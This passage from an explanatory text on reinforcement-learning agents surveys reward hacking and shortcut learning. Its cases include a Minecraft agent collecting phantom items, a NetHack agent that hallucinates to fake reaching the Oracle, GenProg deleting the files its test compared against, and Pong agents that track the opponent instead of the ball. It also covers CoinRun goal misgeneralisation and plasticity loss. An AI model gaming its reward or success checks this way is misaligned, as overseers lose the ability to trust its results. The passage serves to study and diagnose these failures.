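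Krakovna and colleagues argue that failures like these can also happen outside games and simulators, because designers make false assumptions about the real world too, without noticing. Their example is a system for directing traffic whose designers wrongly assume that the road network's software has no bugs.

An experiment from 2002 supports them, because it used physical hardware rather than a simulator. Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to wire up a circuit that would produce a steady wave at 25,000 cycles per second, but withheld capacitors, the parts that would normally set the rhythm. One circuit earned a near-perfect score without producing a steady wave. It had become a radio receiver, with the tracks of the circuit board as its aerial, and was amplifying signals from computers nearby. Those signals looked stable enough over the two milliseconds that the fitness function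 sampled. A longer sample might have shown that the output was not steady, so the measurement was partly to blame.

### An agent that beat its own model of Doom

An environment can also be a neural network, in which case its faults are prediction errors. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber (2018) wanted to train an agent to play the shooting game Doom without running the game for every training step. They trained one network to compress each picture into a short code and another to predict how the code would change. Together these formed a *world model*, an imitation of Doom in which they could train a very small third network, the controller.

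In early experiments, the controller achieved high scores inside the model by moving in a way that sometimes kept the monsters from firing a single fireball. If a fireball did begin to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear, which no move can do in the real game.

The prediction network had learned from recorded play, so it was reliable only in situations like those in the recordings. Elsewhere it made mistakes, some of which favoured the player. The search for a better controller compared scores inside the model, so it tended to select controllers that steered towards those mistakes. The controller also had the unusual advantage of receiving the prediction network's internal state as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber liken to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. They warn that a policy found this way can look good in the model and fail in the actual game.

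This case connects reward hacking with poor representations. The controller got a high score by exploiting a flaw in the network that served as its environment, which represented Doom poorly. A stronger search for controllers would probably have made the problem worse, and a more accurate world model would have left less to exploit.

### Fooling the check for success

Sometimes the designer's goal is right and the game works well enough, but the code that checks for success can be fooled. OpenAI had this problem in 2022 while training agents to play Minecraft, where players gather materials and make increasingly advanced tools. The researchers first trained a network to imitate people in a large collection of online videos. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it particular tasks, rewarding it for getting the items needed along the way.

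Minecraft has a recipe book from which a player can select an item to make. If the player clicks on an item and closes the inventory before the game has laid out the ingredients, the item appears in the inventory although the player has made nothing and used no materials. The player cannot use this phantom item, and the game does not record it as crafted, but the reward function counted it as obtained. The agent learned to collect rewards for phantom items, including a crafting table. Without a real crafting table, it could not make a wooden pickaxe, one of the easier tools in the game. The researchers think this is the main reason that the agent, when trained from their general imitation network, failed to learn even the steps leading up to the pickaxe.

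This exploit lowered the agent's total reward, whereas circling in CoastRunners raised it. In Minecraft, an agent that made real tools could earn much more than one that collected phantoms. The phantom table was a trap because it gave a reward immediately, while the larger rewards required a long series of steps that the agent had not yet learned. A version of the network trained only on the first few minutes of human games avoided the trap, probably because it already tended to make a real table.

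Reward hacking can therefore also cause a low score. A researcher who saw only that the agent never made a pickaxe might conclude that it could not explore well or recognise a crafting table, and might try to improve its network when the fault was in the reward code.

The most peculiar case is from the dungeon game NetHack. Martin Klissarov and colleagues (2024) trained a network to score game situations based on a language model's judgments of progress, and used those scores to reward an agent. They tested the agent on finding the Oracle, a character several levels down. An agent normally has to fight, manage its supplies and find its way to get there, and earlier methods often failed. This agent succeeded 40% of the time.

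The researchers examined the agent's games and found that it spent all its time on the first level, where it hunted for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it, ate it and began to hallucinate. In NetHack, a hallucinating player sees each monster as a random one that changes at every step. Often a monster beside the agent would eventually look like the Oracle. The success check tested whether the Oracle's symbol was next to the agent and did not account for hallucination, so it recorded that the agent had reached the Oracle.

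An older case with the same structure involves GenProg, which repairs programs by evolving changes to their code. In one experiment, its fitness function compared each candidate program's output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files. With nothing left to compare, the test gave a perfect score to that candidate and all its competitors. The researchers found out only when they inspected the programs by hand and saw that they were still broken.

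Dharna and colleagues argue that foundation models, which are large networks trained on very broad data, can "supercharge" failures like these. The NetHack case gives this some support. Earlier algorithms had not found the hallucination trick, and the researchers suspect that the language model's guidance led the agent to explore more deeply, though this is a guess about one agent. The Minecraft case is partial evidence against the claim, because knowledge taken from human play protected one version of the agent from the glitch.

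### Pinball without flippers

Video Pinball was DQN's best game on the human-normalised scale. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, trained a network to play the game and then examined which parts of the screen its choices depended on. They used a technique called *layer-wise relevance propagation*. It starts from the network's estimate for the action it has chosen and works backwards, dividing that number among the units in each layer until it reaches the pixels. A unit i receives

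Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

where Rⱼ is the relevance of a unit j in the layer above and zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributed to it. If a unit has a relevance of 8 and two units below contributed 3 and 1 to it, they receive 6 and 2. The relevances of all the pixels add up to the original estimate, and plotting them over the screen gives a heatmap of what mattered to the decision.

In pinball, the player is supposed to use the flippers, two paddles at the bottom of the table, to keep the ball from falling out. The player can also nudge the table to shift the ball, but the game penalises too much nudging as a "tilt". The trained agent ignored the flippers and played entirely by nudging.

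At the start of a ball, the heatmaps highlight the ball and a pipe at the top right of the table. The agent nudged the ball towards the pipe and sent it through exactly four times. Each pass earned points, and the fourth earned an extra ball. The agent appeared to keep count using a row of icons at the bottom of the screen, which change with each pass and are also highlighted in the heatmaps. After the fourth pass, no more extra balls are available until the player loses one. The screen flashed white, and the highlighting moved from the icons to another pipe at the top left. The agent nudged the ball across the table and then bounced it through the left pipe repeatedly. Each pass earned as many points as a pass through the right pipe and also increased a bonus that the game awards when the ball is lost. The agent nudged often enough to steer the ball without triggering a tilt.

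Lapuschkin and colleagues say that people might regard this as cheating, but also call it highly strategic. Both descriptions seem fair. The agent secured an extra ball before collecting points, and few people could steer a pinball by nudges alone. But its skill depended on a flaw in the simulation, because a real pinball machine would tilt after a few strong shoves. If an update forbade so much nudging, the agent would lose its only method, because it had learned to play without the flippers. The heatmaps show that the flippers hardly affected its choices, but not whether its network had formed features for them and left them unused.

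Lapuschkin and colleagues trained their own network rather than using the one that earned DQN's top score. They used a publicly available program that reproduces DQN's method and architecture. Two networks with the same design can learn different strategies, so the result suggests, but does not prove, that DQN earned its score in the same way.

The scores are partly consistent with this idea. Random button presses earned almost as many points at Video Pinball as the human tester did, so a player evidently does not need to use the flippers skilfully to score. But when Nair and colleagues started DQN from positions that a person had reached, it did no better than random play. An agent that could steer the ball by nudging from anywhere on the table should have done better. DQN may have learned a narrower routine that worked only from the usual start, or a different trick.

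### How much the collections prove

One well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of failure can happen, and the collections contain dozens. They also show that similar failures recur with different methods. In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk by scoring them on their average speed over the ground, but he got tall, rigid creatures that gained speed by falling over. Dharna and colleagues report that reinforcement learning later produced closely related tricks in another simulator.

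Exploits can also recur within a single project. William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their model to forbid this, but the next results broke a different law of physics. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

The collections cannot show how common such failures are, because they include the surprises but not the experiments that went as planned. A list of 60 cases could come from 600 projects if one in ten runs into a serious exploit, or from 60,000 if only one in a thousand does. Lehman and colleagues infer from the number and variety of their stories that surprise is common in digital evolution, and most people in the field may well agree. But the claim needs a measured rate, which Lehman and colleagues suggest getting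 by surveying researchers. Researchers have since measured rates of such failures for language models in experiments where they counted every attempt.

Selection affects which kinds of failure the collections include, as well as how many. Dharna and colleagues asked for stories in which AI surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe", and gave a sample story to show how surprising the stories should be. A dull exploit that added 5% to a score would have had little chance of inclusion. Other cases are missing because researchers fix the bug, rerun the experiment and publish only the final result, which Lehman and colleagues describe as a convention of academic papers. Others must have gone unnoticed. There are therefore certainly more failures than the collections suggest, but the typical failure is probably less spectacular.

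The three collections are not independent. Krakovna is an organiser of *AI Finds A Way*, as are Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune, who led the evolution collection. Some stories appear in more than one collection, including CoastRunners and a robot claw that only seemed to be holding an object, and these are not necessarily better supported than stories that appear only once.

First-hand testimony makes the stories more reliable than the rumours they replaced, but some retellings get details wrong. Dharna and colleagues write that agents in the 2021 NetHack competition learned to camp on the early levels, although programmers had written some of that behaviour by hand. They also say the StarCraft agents' escape happened after a patch for the shield exploit, whereas Foerster places it in the first experiments without shaping rewards. Neither error casts doubt on the exploit itself, but a reader who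 wants to know exactly what caused a failure will need to check the original experiment.

Researchers don't always agree on what counts as a failure. Lehman and colleagues describe a simulated six-legged robot whose designers asked for many different ways of walking, including one in which no foot ever touched the ground, which they thought was impossible. The robot turned over and walked on its elbows, and Lehman and colleagues list this as a valid solution. Dharna and colleagues compare the elbow-walker to a humanoid robot that learned to slide along on its hips with its feet in the air, but they call the sliding an exploit. Krakovna and colleagues concede that they have no objective way to separate a hack from an inventive solution.

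Researchers can also mistake a valid solution for an exploit. Babak Hodjat and his team once evolved a set of rules that seemed too short to do its job, so they assumed it was exploiting a bug. They tested it on every possible case, and it was correct in all of them. The set was short because it relied on the order in which the software evaluated the rules.

The collections hold few failures of representation, which is their largest gap as a source for explaining high scores. Krakovna's list leaves most of them out by design, because it covers hacks of the stated objective. The call for *AI Finds A Way* asked for cases of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent trained on a correct reward competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. However, none of the 26 accounts is a clear example. One likely reason is that exploits are easy to see. Anyone who watches the boat go round in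 circles or the platforms blink can tell that something is wrong. An agent that relies on a shortcut looks competent until someone removes the shortcut, and a researcher who is pleased with the score has little reason to remove it.

The evolution collection has one good exception. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted to evolve networks that could learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. They changed the edible objects in every generation so that evolution could not build in the answer. The networks scored well, but the best ones had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory inputs, including those that identified the object in front of them.

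The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could choose correctly every time by eating every other object. The reward was right and the software worked as intended, but the networks had learned the order of presentation and nothing about the objects. Shuffling the order solved the problem. The researchers had noticed the shortcut because the networks were too sparse to be doing the task. It would have been much harder to spot in a network as large as DQN's.

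## Policies that rely on cues people would not use

The evolved networks that ate every second object learned nothing about food, even though their reward was correct and their simulator worked. A network trained on millions of Atari frames can fail in the same way with no sign of it in the score. The clearest case is Pong, even though it is one of the two games at which DQN looked strong against both the human tester and the world record.

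### How training settles on a cue

For networks that sort pictures into two classes, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give a formal account of which features training favours. They call a feature f *useful* if

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

for some positive number ρ, where x is a picture, y is its correct label (+1 or −1) and E is the average over all pictures. A useful feature tends to be high for one class and low for the other. Ordinary training favours features for this property alone, so a faint pattern that no person would notice counts for as much as an equally predictive tail or pair of ears.

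An agent learns from rewards instead of labels, but its training is just as indifferent to why a feature predicts well. Consider an invented Pong player that only has to predict the height h at which the ball will arrive, measured from the middle of the screen. It has one feature for the ball, b, and one for the opponent's paddle, p, and its prediction is

w₁b + w₂p

After each attempt, training changes each weight in proportion to the remaining error times that weight's feature. Suppose the ball and the opponent's paddle are always at the same height during training, but the paddle is larger and steadier on the screen, so its feature is twice as strong. Then b = h and p = 2h. If both weights start at zero, the paddle's weight grows twice as fast as the ball's, and the error reaches zero when w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0.4. The ball then contributes 0.2h to the prediction and the paddle contributes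 0.8h.

There is then no error left to correct, so more training will never shift the weight from the paddle to the ball. But if someone freezes the opponent in the middle of the screen, p is zero, and the player moves up only 10 pixels when a ball arrives 50 pixels above the middle.

### Pong without a visible opponent

Real Pong has a similar structure. The game's built-in opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, recorded positions over 100,000 frames of random play and found a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. A straight-line prediction from the paddle's height therefore accounts for about 99.2% of the variation in the ball's height (0.996 squared), so a network that follows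 the opponent's paddle has very little error to learn from.

Researchers noticed the problem while building agents whose decisions people can read. Such an agent receives a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels. It works out relations between the objects, such as distances, and chooses its action with a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests. In Pong, the tests compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The ball flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable cue than the ball.

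To find out whether pixel-based agents had learned the same trick, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but left it in play. The performance of both kinds of agent dropped to the level of random button presses. This result alone doesn't show that they had learned the trick, because a network might also fail when the missing opponent makes the screen unfamiliar.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, report scores for a gentler change. Whenever the ball is heading towards the agent, their program holds the opponent still by overwriting its height in the game's memory. Every object on the screen is familiar and the task is no harder. DQN went from winning by 19 points to losing by 15, and PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, went from winning by 18 to losing by 15. IMPALA,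 an agent designed for training on many machines at once, still won by 6 points, down from 9, so the shortcut isn't inevitable.

The most convincing evidence that the agents relied on the opponent's paddle comes from retraining them without it. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects that their readable agents received, then trained them again. The retrained agents could play whether the opponent was visible or hidden. In ordinary Pong they scored 17.5 on average, compared with 17.2 for the agents that could see the opponent, so it was not possible to tell from ordinary scores which agents were following the ball.

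### What importance maps leave out

Before these experiments, the usual method of inspecting agents had revealed no problem. This method uses *importance maps*, such as Lapuschkin and colleagues' heatmaps for Video Pinball. For Pong agents trained with PPO and DQN, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, so a person looking at them would naturally suppose that the agents watch the ball and aim away from the opponent.

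The maps weren't exactly wrong, since the ball supplies a fifth of the invented player's prediction and an accurate map would highlight it. But a map shows only where the relevant pixels are, not what the network computes from them or how the agent would behave if one of the highlighted objects stopped moving. An agent that used the ball to decide when to move and the opponent to decide where could have the same map as an agent that did the opposite.

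This problem affects the pinball evidence less. Anyone watching that agent can see that it never uses the flippers, so the conclusion doesn't rest on the heatmaps alone. In Pong, an agent that follows the opponent moves in nearly the same way as one that follows the ball, so researchers had to change the game to tell them apart.

### HackAtari

Pong is only one game, and its shortcut is unusually good. To find out whether agents have similar weaknesses in other games, Blüml and colleagues built HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 variants of over 30 Atari games. The original source code isn't public, so HackAtari alters the console's memory while a game is running. Most variants remove a difficulty or change only how something looks. Earlier tests had often made games harder, so a lower score could be due only to the added difficulty.

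Blüml and colleagues tested six pixel-based algorithms on 17 games. Each agent had trained on 200 million frames of the original game and did not learn further during the tests. The researchers also tested people recruited online on 15 of the games. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played one variant of it for 15 minutes. The researchers planned for at least eight people per game, and the final analysis covered 128 people in total.

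To compare an agent or a person across the two versions, Blüml and colleagues calculate a performance change:

[(variant score − random play on variant) − (original score − random play on original)] / |original score − random play on original|

In Breakout, for instance, IMPALA scored 303 on the original and 76 on a variant, and random play scores about 1 on both. After subtracting the random score, the change is (75 − 302) / 302, or about −75%. A change of −100% means that the agent does no better than random play on the variant.

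| Game | Change in the variant | People | DQN | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | Player looks like a paint roller | 115 → 360 | 867 → 71 | 1,215 → 205 |
| Asterix | Player is a different character | 1,358 → 20,384 | 10,212 → 3,812 | 3,543 → 240,218 |
| Bank Heist | Police cars replace two banks | 269 → 242 | 1,064 → 0 | 388 → 0 |
| Bowling | Only the top two pins stand | 110 → 192 | 34 → 41 | 45 → 62 |
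| Boxing | Player is red | −2.8 → −0.9 | 92 → −2 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball are red | 8.4 → 10.3 | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Freeway | All cars stand still | 17.7 → 35.8 | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite | Ice floes line up and stay still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 |
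| Pong | Opponent freezes after its shot | −15.2 → −12.2 | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| River Raid | Player can fire only when necessary | 2,407 → 13,223 | 14,030 → 757 | 17,421 → 1,656 |
| Seaquest | No enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 5,916 → 268 | 951 → 0 |
| Space Invaders | Shields move by three pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Star Gunner | No mountains | 2,436 → 2,937 | 59,269 → 50,838 | 166,881 → 171,169 |

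People scored higher on the variant in 13 of the 15 games, slightly lower in Bank Heist and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based agents, lost more than half its score in ten games, and the other algorithms lost more.

Agents can score much worse after changes that a person would hardly notice. Moving the shields in Space Invaders by one pixel cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 1,314. When the agent's boxer was coloured red, every algorithm went from winning comfortably to nearly drawing. These networks typically receive greyscale images, so a new colour changes only the brightness of their input. The effect also depends on which object changes. PPO scored 413 at Breakout when all the bricks were red, slightly more than on the original game, but only 4 when the paddle and ball were red.

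The failures can be erratic, as in Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic. When all the cars were stopped, people doubled their number of crossings, while DQN's score fell to zero. PPO scored about 8 in this variant but 39 in another where the cars also stop, apparently at the edge of the road. IMPALA, by contrast, scored 35 in the first and 11 in the second. An agent that had learned to walk forwards whenever no car was in the way would have done well in both.

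### How much the comparison with people shows

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The study's design makes this less certain than it appears from the table, partly because people always played the variant last. Some of the human gain must come from practice, because by then people had played the game for at least 25 minutes and could keep learning during the variant, whereas the agents could not.

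The variants that change only a game's appearance give a rough idea of how much practice raised people's scores. People gained about 23% at Breakout with a red paddle and ball, and about 21% at Space Invaders with shifted shields. If practice adds only that much, it doesn't explain a fivefold gain at Frostbite. But scores also tripled at Amidar, where only the player's appearance changed, although that estimate is very uncertain because so few people played each game (the 95% interval for the variant runs from 52 to 930). If half the participants had played the variant first, the researchers could have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the variant being easier.

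The argument holds even if people didn't improve, however. If their scores held up, the variants were no harder, so extra difficulty can't explain the agents' losses. People's scores did hold up in nearly every game. Even in Ms. Pac-Man, where people had the most trouble, they lost about 37% by the performance-change formula, while DQN lost about 90%. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the participants may have been tired, or may have learned a safe route that the new maze didn't have, which would be a human shortcut.

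An agent can also lose a large percentage of its score and still have a high one. IMPALA's average over all the variants, leaving out the best and worst quarters of the results, was still above the professional reference. But that reference comes from the original games, and points are easier to earn in some variants. In the Asterix variant, even random play earns about nine times as many points as it does in the original. Compared with the people in the study, who played the same versions, IMPALA scored higher in 12 of the 15 original games but in only five of the variants.

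The larger difficulty is that a drop in score shows only that the policy depended on something in the original game, not what it depended on or whether that cue was a poor one. In Pong, researchers found the cue, removed it and got an agent that no longer needed it, but they haven't done this for most of the other games.

In Kangaroo, the failure may be due mostly to the reward. The player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a baby kangaroo, but Delfosse and colleagues point out that an agent can earn more reward by staying on the bottom floor and punching monkeys. An agent that has learned to do this will earn nothing once the monkeys are gone, however well it represents the screen. When Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for progress towards the baby, their agents finished the level. Kangaroo is therefore at least partly a case of reward hacking, like CoastRunners, and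 it would be a mistake to count it as evidence of poor representations.

### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

If pixel-based networks form the wrong features, one remedy is to supply better ones. *Object-based* agents receive either the positions of objects such as the ball and the player, or a picture with everything except the objects blanked out. People use a great deal of other knowledge when they play a new game, but dividing the screen into objects is an obvious place to start.

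Object-based input helped in HackAtari, particularly when only the appearance of a game changed. With a red boxer, PPO's score fell from 99 to −1 when it saw ordinary pictures, but from 94 to 80 when it saw only the parts of the picture containing objects. The decision-tree agents lost about 20% of their performance overall, less than any other kind, and under 30% in nine of the 15 games. But when a variant changed how the game worked, all the object-based agents still performed much worse in most cases.

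One reason may be how agents usually receive positions. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most object-based agents measure positions from a fixed corner of the screen. In Asterix, a cauldron five steps to the right of the player then produces different numbers on every platform, and the agent has to learn the same response again and again. They measured positions from the player instead, so that each object's position became

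Δp = p(object) − p(player)

If the whole scene shifts by c, both terms on the right change by c and their difference stays the same. The network receives the same numbers, so it computes its action in the same way.

On ten HackAtari variants, an agent with a simple network lost 62% of its score when it used fixed positions and 7% when it used relative ones. For an agent with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the losses were 30% and 4%. The agents that used relative positions also scored higher on the original games overall, though not in Pong or Kangaroo.

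A pixel-based PPO agent lost 7% on these ten variants, which seems to contradict the earlier study. The choice of variants probably explains much of the difference. For example, the Pong variant deletes the opponent only from the list of objects, so the pixel-based agent was playing ordinary Pong. When Derstroff and colleagues shifted the game within the picture, the pixel-based agent lost 88%, the agents with fixed positions lost 44% and 50%, and the agents with relative positions lost almost nothing. How agents rank on robustness depends heavily on which changes the testers choose.

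The relative agents also owe part of their success to their designers, who understood the game and chose which object to measure positions from. The agents didn't discover this representation themselves. In a simple game of tag, the transformer agent made about 22 catches per episode when it measured positions from itself, but 1.4 when it measured from a fixed landmark and 0.7 when it measured from a randomly moving bystander.

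### Memorised sequences of actions

An agent can succeed in a deterministic game by memorising a sequence of button presses, with hardly any use of the screen. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) note in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that agents tend to do this when their training is not varied enough. Because of this risk, Nair and colleagues started DQN from positions that people had reached.

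The usual way to stop an agent from relying on a memorised sequence of actions is to make the game sometimes repeat the agent's previous action in place of the new one. Many researchers have used this setting since about 2018, and *JAXtari* (2026) lists it among the standard ways of making Atari games less deterministic. A common choice is a 25% chance of a repeat. If a memorised sequence contains 20 changes of action, the chance that every change happens on time is then 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. An agent that decides fifteen times a second can make 20 changes in less than a second and a half, so a long sequence has practically no chance of running as it did in training, and the agent has to look at the screen to find out where it is.

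Agents can still learn shortcuts when the game randomly repeats their actions. Blüml and colleagues report that they trained their agents with a 25% chance of a repeat, and most still followed the opponent in Pong. The opponent follows the ball whether or not the game repeats an action, so the shortcut remains as reliable as before.

### A correct reward and the wrong goal

CoinRun is a platform game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. A program can generate as many levels as the researchers need, so memorising them is impractical. The coin is the only source of reward, and it is what the designer wants the agent to collect. In every standard level, however, the player starts at the far left and the coin is at the far right.

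Langosco and colleagues trained agents on these levels and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided enemies and jumped over gaps, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent but pursues the wrong goal. Running right had worked as well as seeking the coin throughout training, and was presumably easier to learn.

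The test score can hide this too. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent that did not seek the coin still collected it in 55.50% by running into it. The difference of about four percentage points could come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues also examined the network's estimate of future reward, which the training algorithm uses to improve the policy. Across 950 images, the estimate was higher near the end of the level, but the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. An importance map of the estimate highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, but it did highlight the coin, so a reader of the map could easily have overestimated the coin's effect. The policy also didn't match the estimate. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the estimate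 was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran straight through the wall all 114 times it got there.

These results show what the network's outputs depend on, but not whether the network had a feature for the coin and didn't use it, never formed one, or formed one and lost it later in training.

Memorised sequences and goal misgeneralisation both lead to low scores in new situations, and Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test to separate them. Let τ be the path an agent takes in the new situation. They calculate how probable that path would be for an agent pursuing some goal or other, p_agt(τ), and how probable it would be for a mere device that follows a rule with no goal, p_dev(τ). The failure is goal misgeneralisation if the reward is low and, on average,

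p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

In a small grid world, one policy went to where the goal used to be, and a test gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. The test gave a probability of 0.07 for another policy, which had memorised a route and moved at random when it started somewhere else. The calculation is impractical for large games, so researchers have to judge whether a policy is pursuing a goal by watching how it behaves.

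CoinRun shows how a representation failure differs from reward hacking. The boat in CoastRunners kept scoring highly on the reward it trained on for as long as it circled, whereas the CoinRun agent scores badly on its training reward when the coin moves. A designer could therefore check whether the training reward stays high while the behaviour goes wrong. If it does, the reward is at fault. If the reward falls as soon as conditions change, the agent has probably learned the wrong cue or can't cope with the new conditions.

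The two problems also need different fixes. In CoinRun, the reward is already correct, so the fix is to make the training levels more varied, which works well. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. In CoastRunners, more varied courses might have made a high-scoring loop harder to find, but the game would still have rewarded hitting targets rather than finishing.

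### Whether such cues are really poor

One could object to calling these representations poor, and the best evidence for that objection comes from Ilyas and colleagues. They altered each picture in a standard collection so slightly that people could hardly see a difference, but enough that a trained network put it in another class. They then relabelled each picture with that class, so the whole collection looked mislabelled to people. A picture that was plainly of a dog, for example, might now be labelled "cat".

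A new network trained on this collection did well on ordinary pictures with correct labels. Learning from the visible shapes in the training pictures would have led it to wrong answers, so it must have learned from the faint patterns that the alterations had introduced. Those patterns also occur in ordinary pictures and help to predict what is in them. A network that uses them therefore isn't making a mistake by the standard of its training, even though people can't see them.

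Not every case works this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes alterations that exploit predictive patterns from those that exploit one network's blind spots, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that the second type exists. But the objection needs only one well-supported case. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the question of whether people would also use such patterns if they could recognise them. If they would, a cue's strangeness to people is not an argument against it.

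The objection seems right within limits, and it applies to Pong. The opponent's paddle is an excellent guide to the ball's height, perhaps a steadier one than a flickering ball. A designer who only wants to beat that opponent has no reason to mind if the agent relies on the paddle. A representation is therefore poor only relative to the designer's purpose, and training sometimes doesn't specify that purpose. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of the 102 cases they counted. Nothing in its training had shown whether the goal was defined by colour or by shape.

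The reply is that a cue's success in training doesn't show how long it will last. Ilyas and colleagues tested their network on pictures of the same kind as the originals, where the faint patterns still held. They also define a stricter property, which a feature has only if it remains predictive after the worst alteration from some permitted set:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

Here δ is the alteration and γ is a positive number. The faint patterns are useful but fail this stricter test, because a tiny change can reverse them. The opponent's paddle in Pong fails a similar test if the permitted changes include freezing it, and the coin's position fails if they include moving the coin.

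Designers have to choose which changes to a game an agent should handle, because the training reward doesn't specify them. In standard Pong, an agent that follows the opponent's paddle wins about as often as one that follows the ball, so the reward gives it almost no incentive to follow the ball instead. A designer who wants the agent to play well against other opponents needs to train or test it against opponents that move differently.

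## Networks that lose the features they need

The agents that followed the opponent's paddle in Pong had a feature that predicted reward almost perfectly, though a person would not have chosen it. A network can also fail by losing most of its features during training, along with the ability to form new ones. This usually leads to a low score, often on a game that people play reasonably well, so it is more relevant to DQN's worst results than to its best.

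A network's *plasticity* is its ability to adapt quickly to new targets. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), networks lose plasticity under the conditions found in reinforcement learning.

### How an agent can train its features away

An image classifier trains on fixed labels, but DQN's training targets keep changing. The target for each estimate is the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next screen, which comes from a slightly older copy of the same network. Researchers call this *bootstrapping*. The targets change because a newer copy regularly replaces the older one and because the policy earns higher returns as it improves.

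Suppose an untrained network predicts a return of 5 on every screen of a game in which the agent never scores. With γ = 0.99 and no reward, the first target is 4.95. Once the network has learned to predict 4.95 and the older copy that computes the targets has been updated to match, the next target is 4.90. After 500 such rounds it is about 0.03. The training is working properly, since the agent's true return is zero. But a network that gives the same answer on every screen doesn't need features that distinguish one screen from another, and nothing in the training preserves them.

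Lost features can be hard to recover. DQN and many other networks use units called ReLUs, which add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. If a unit's total is negative on every screen, small changes to its weights don't affect its output, so training stops adjusting them. The unit keeps outputting zero unless the layers below it change enough to make its total positive on some screens.

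Suppose the agent finally scores a point on screen A but none on screen B. If both screens produce the same single feature with the value 1, and the last layer multiplies it by a weight w, the network predicts w for both. The best compromise is w = 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 on each screen. With separate features for A and B, the last layer could fit both exactly. The earlier layers may still learn to separate the screens, but they will learn slowly if many of their units no longer respond to training.

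### Three measures

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many independent features a network was really using. They recorded the network's features on many screens in a matrix Φ, with one row per screen and one column per feature. The singular values of this matrix, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d, measure how strongly the rows extend in each of d independent directions. The *effective rank* is the smallest k for which

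(σ₁ + … + σₖ) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 0.99

If four features have singular values of 60, 39, 0.6 and 0.4, the effective rank is 2, because the first two values make up 99% of the total. If all four values are 25, the effective rank is 4.

This ratio stays the same if every feature shrinks by half, so it can fail to detect that all of a network's features are shrinking toward zero. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore count the singular values above a fixed threshold, after adjusting for the number of screens. Because papers measure rank in different ways, their results are often not directly comparable.

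A second measure looks at single units. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give each neuron i a score

sᵢ = E|hᵢ(x)| / [(1/H) Σₖ E|hₖ(x)|]

where hᵢ(x) is the neuron's output on screen x, E is the average over screens and H is the number of neurons in the layer. A neuron is *dormant* if its score is at or below a chosen threshold. If a layer's average output is 2 and one neuron averages 0.1, that neuron scores 0.05. It counts as dormant at a threshold of 0.1 but not at 0.025, and Sokar and colleagues use both thresholds in different experiments.

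The most direct measure is to give the network something new to learn. Lyle and colleagues copy a network partway through its training, train the copy on new targets for a fixed number of steps, and calculate the remaining error

E[(g(x) − f(x))²]

where g is the retrained copy and f supplies the new targets. They call a rise in this error over the course of training *capacity loss*.

### What the first experiments found

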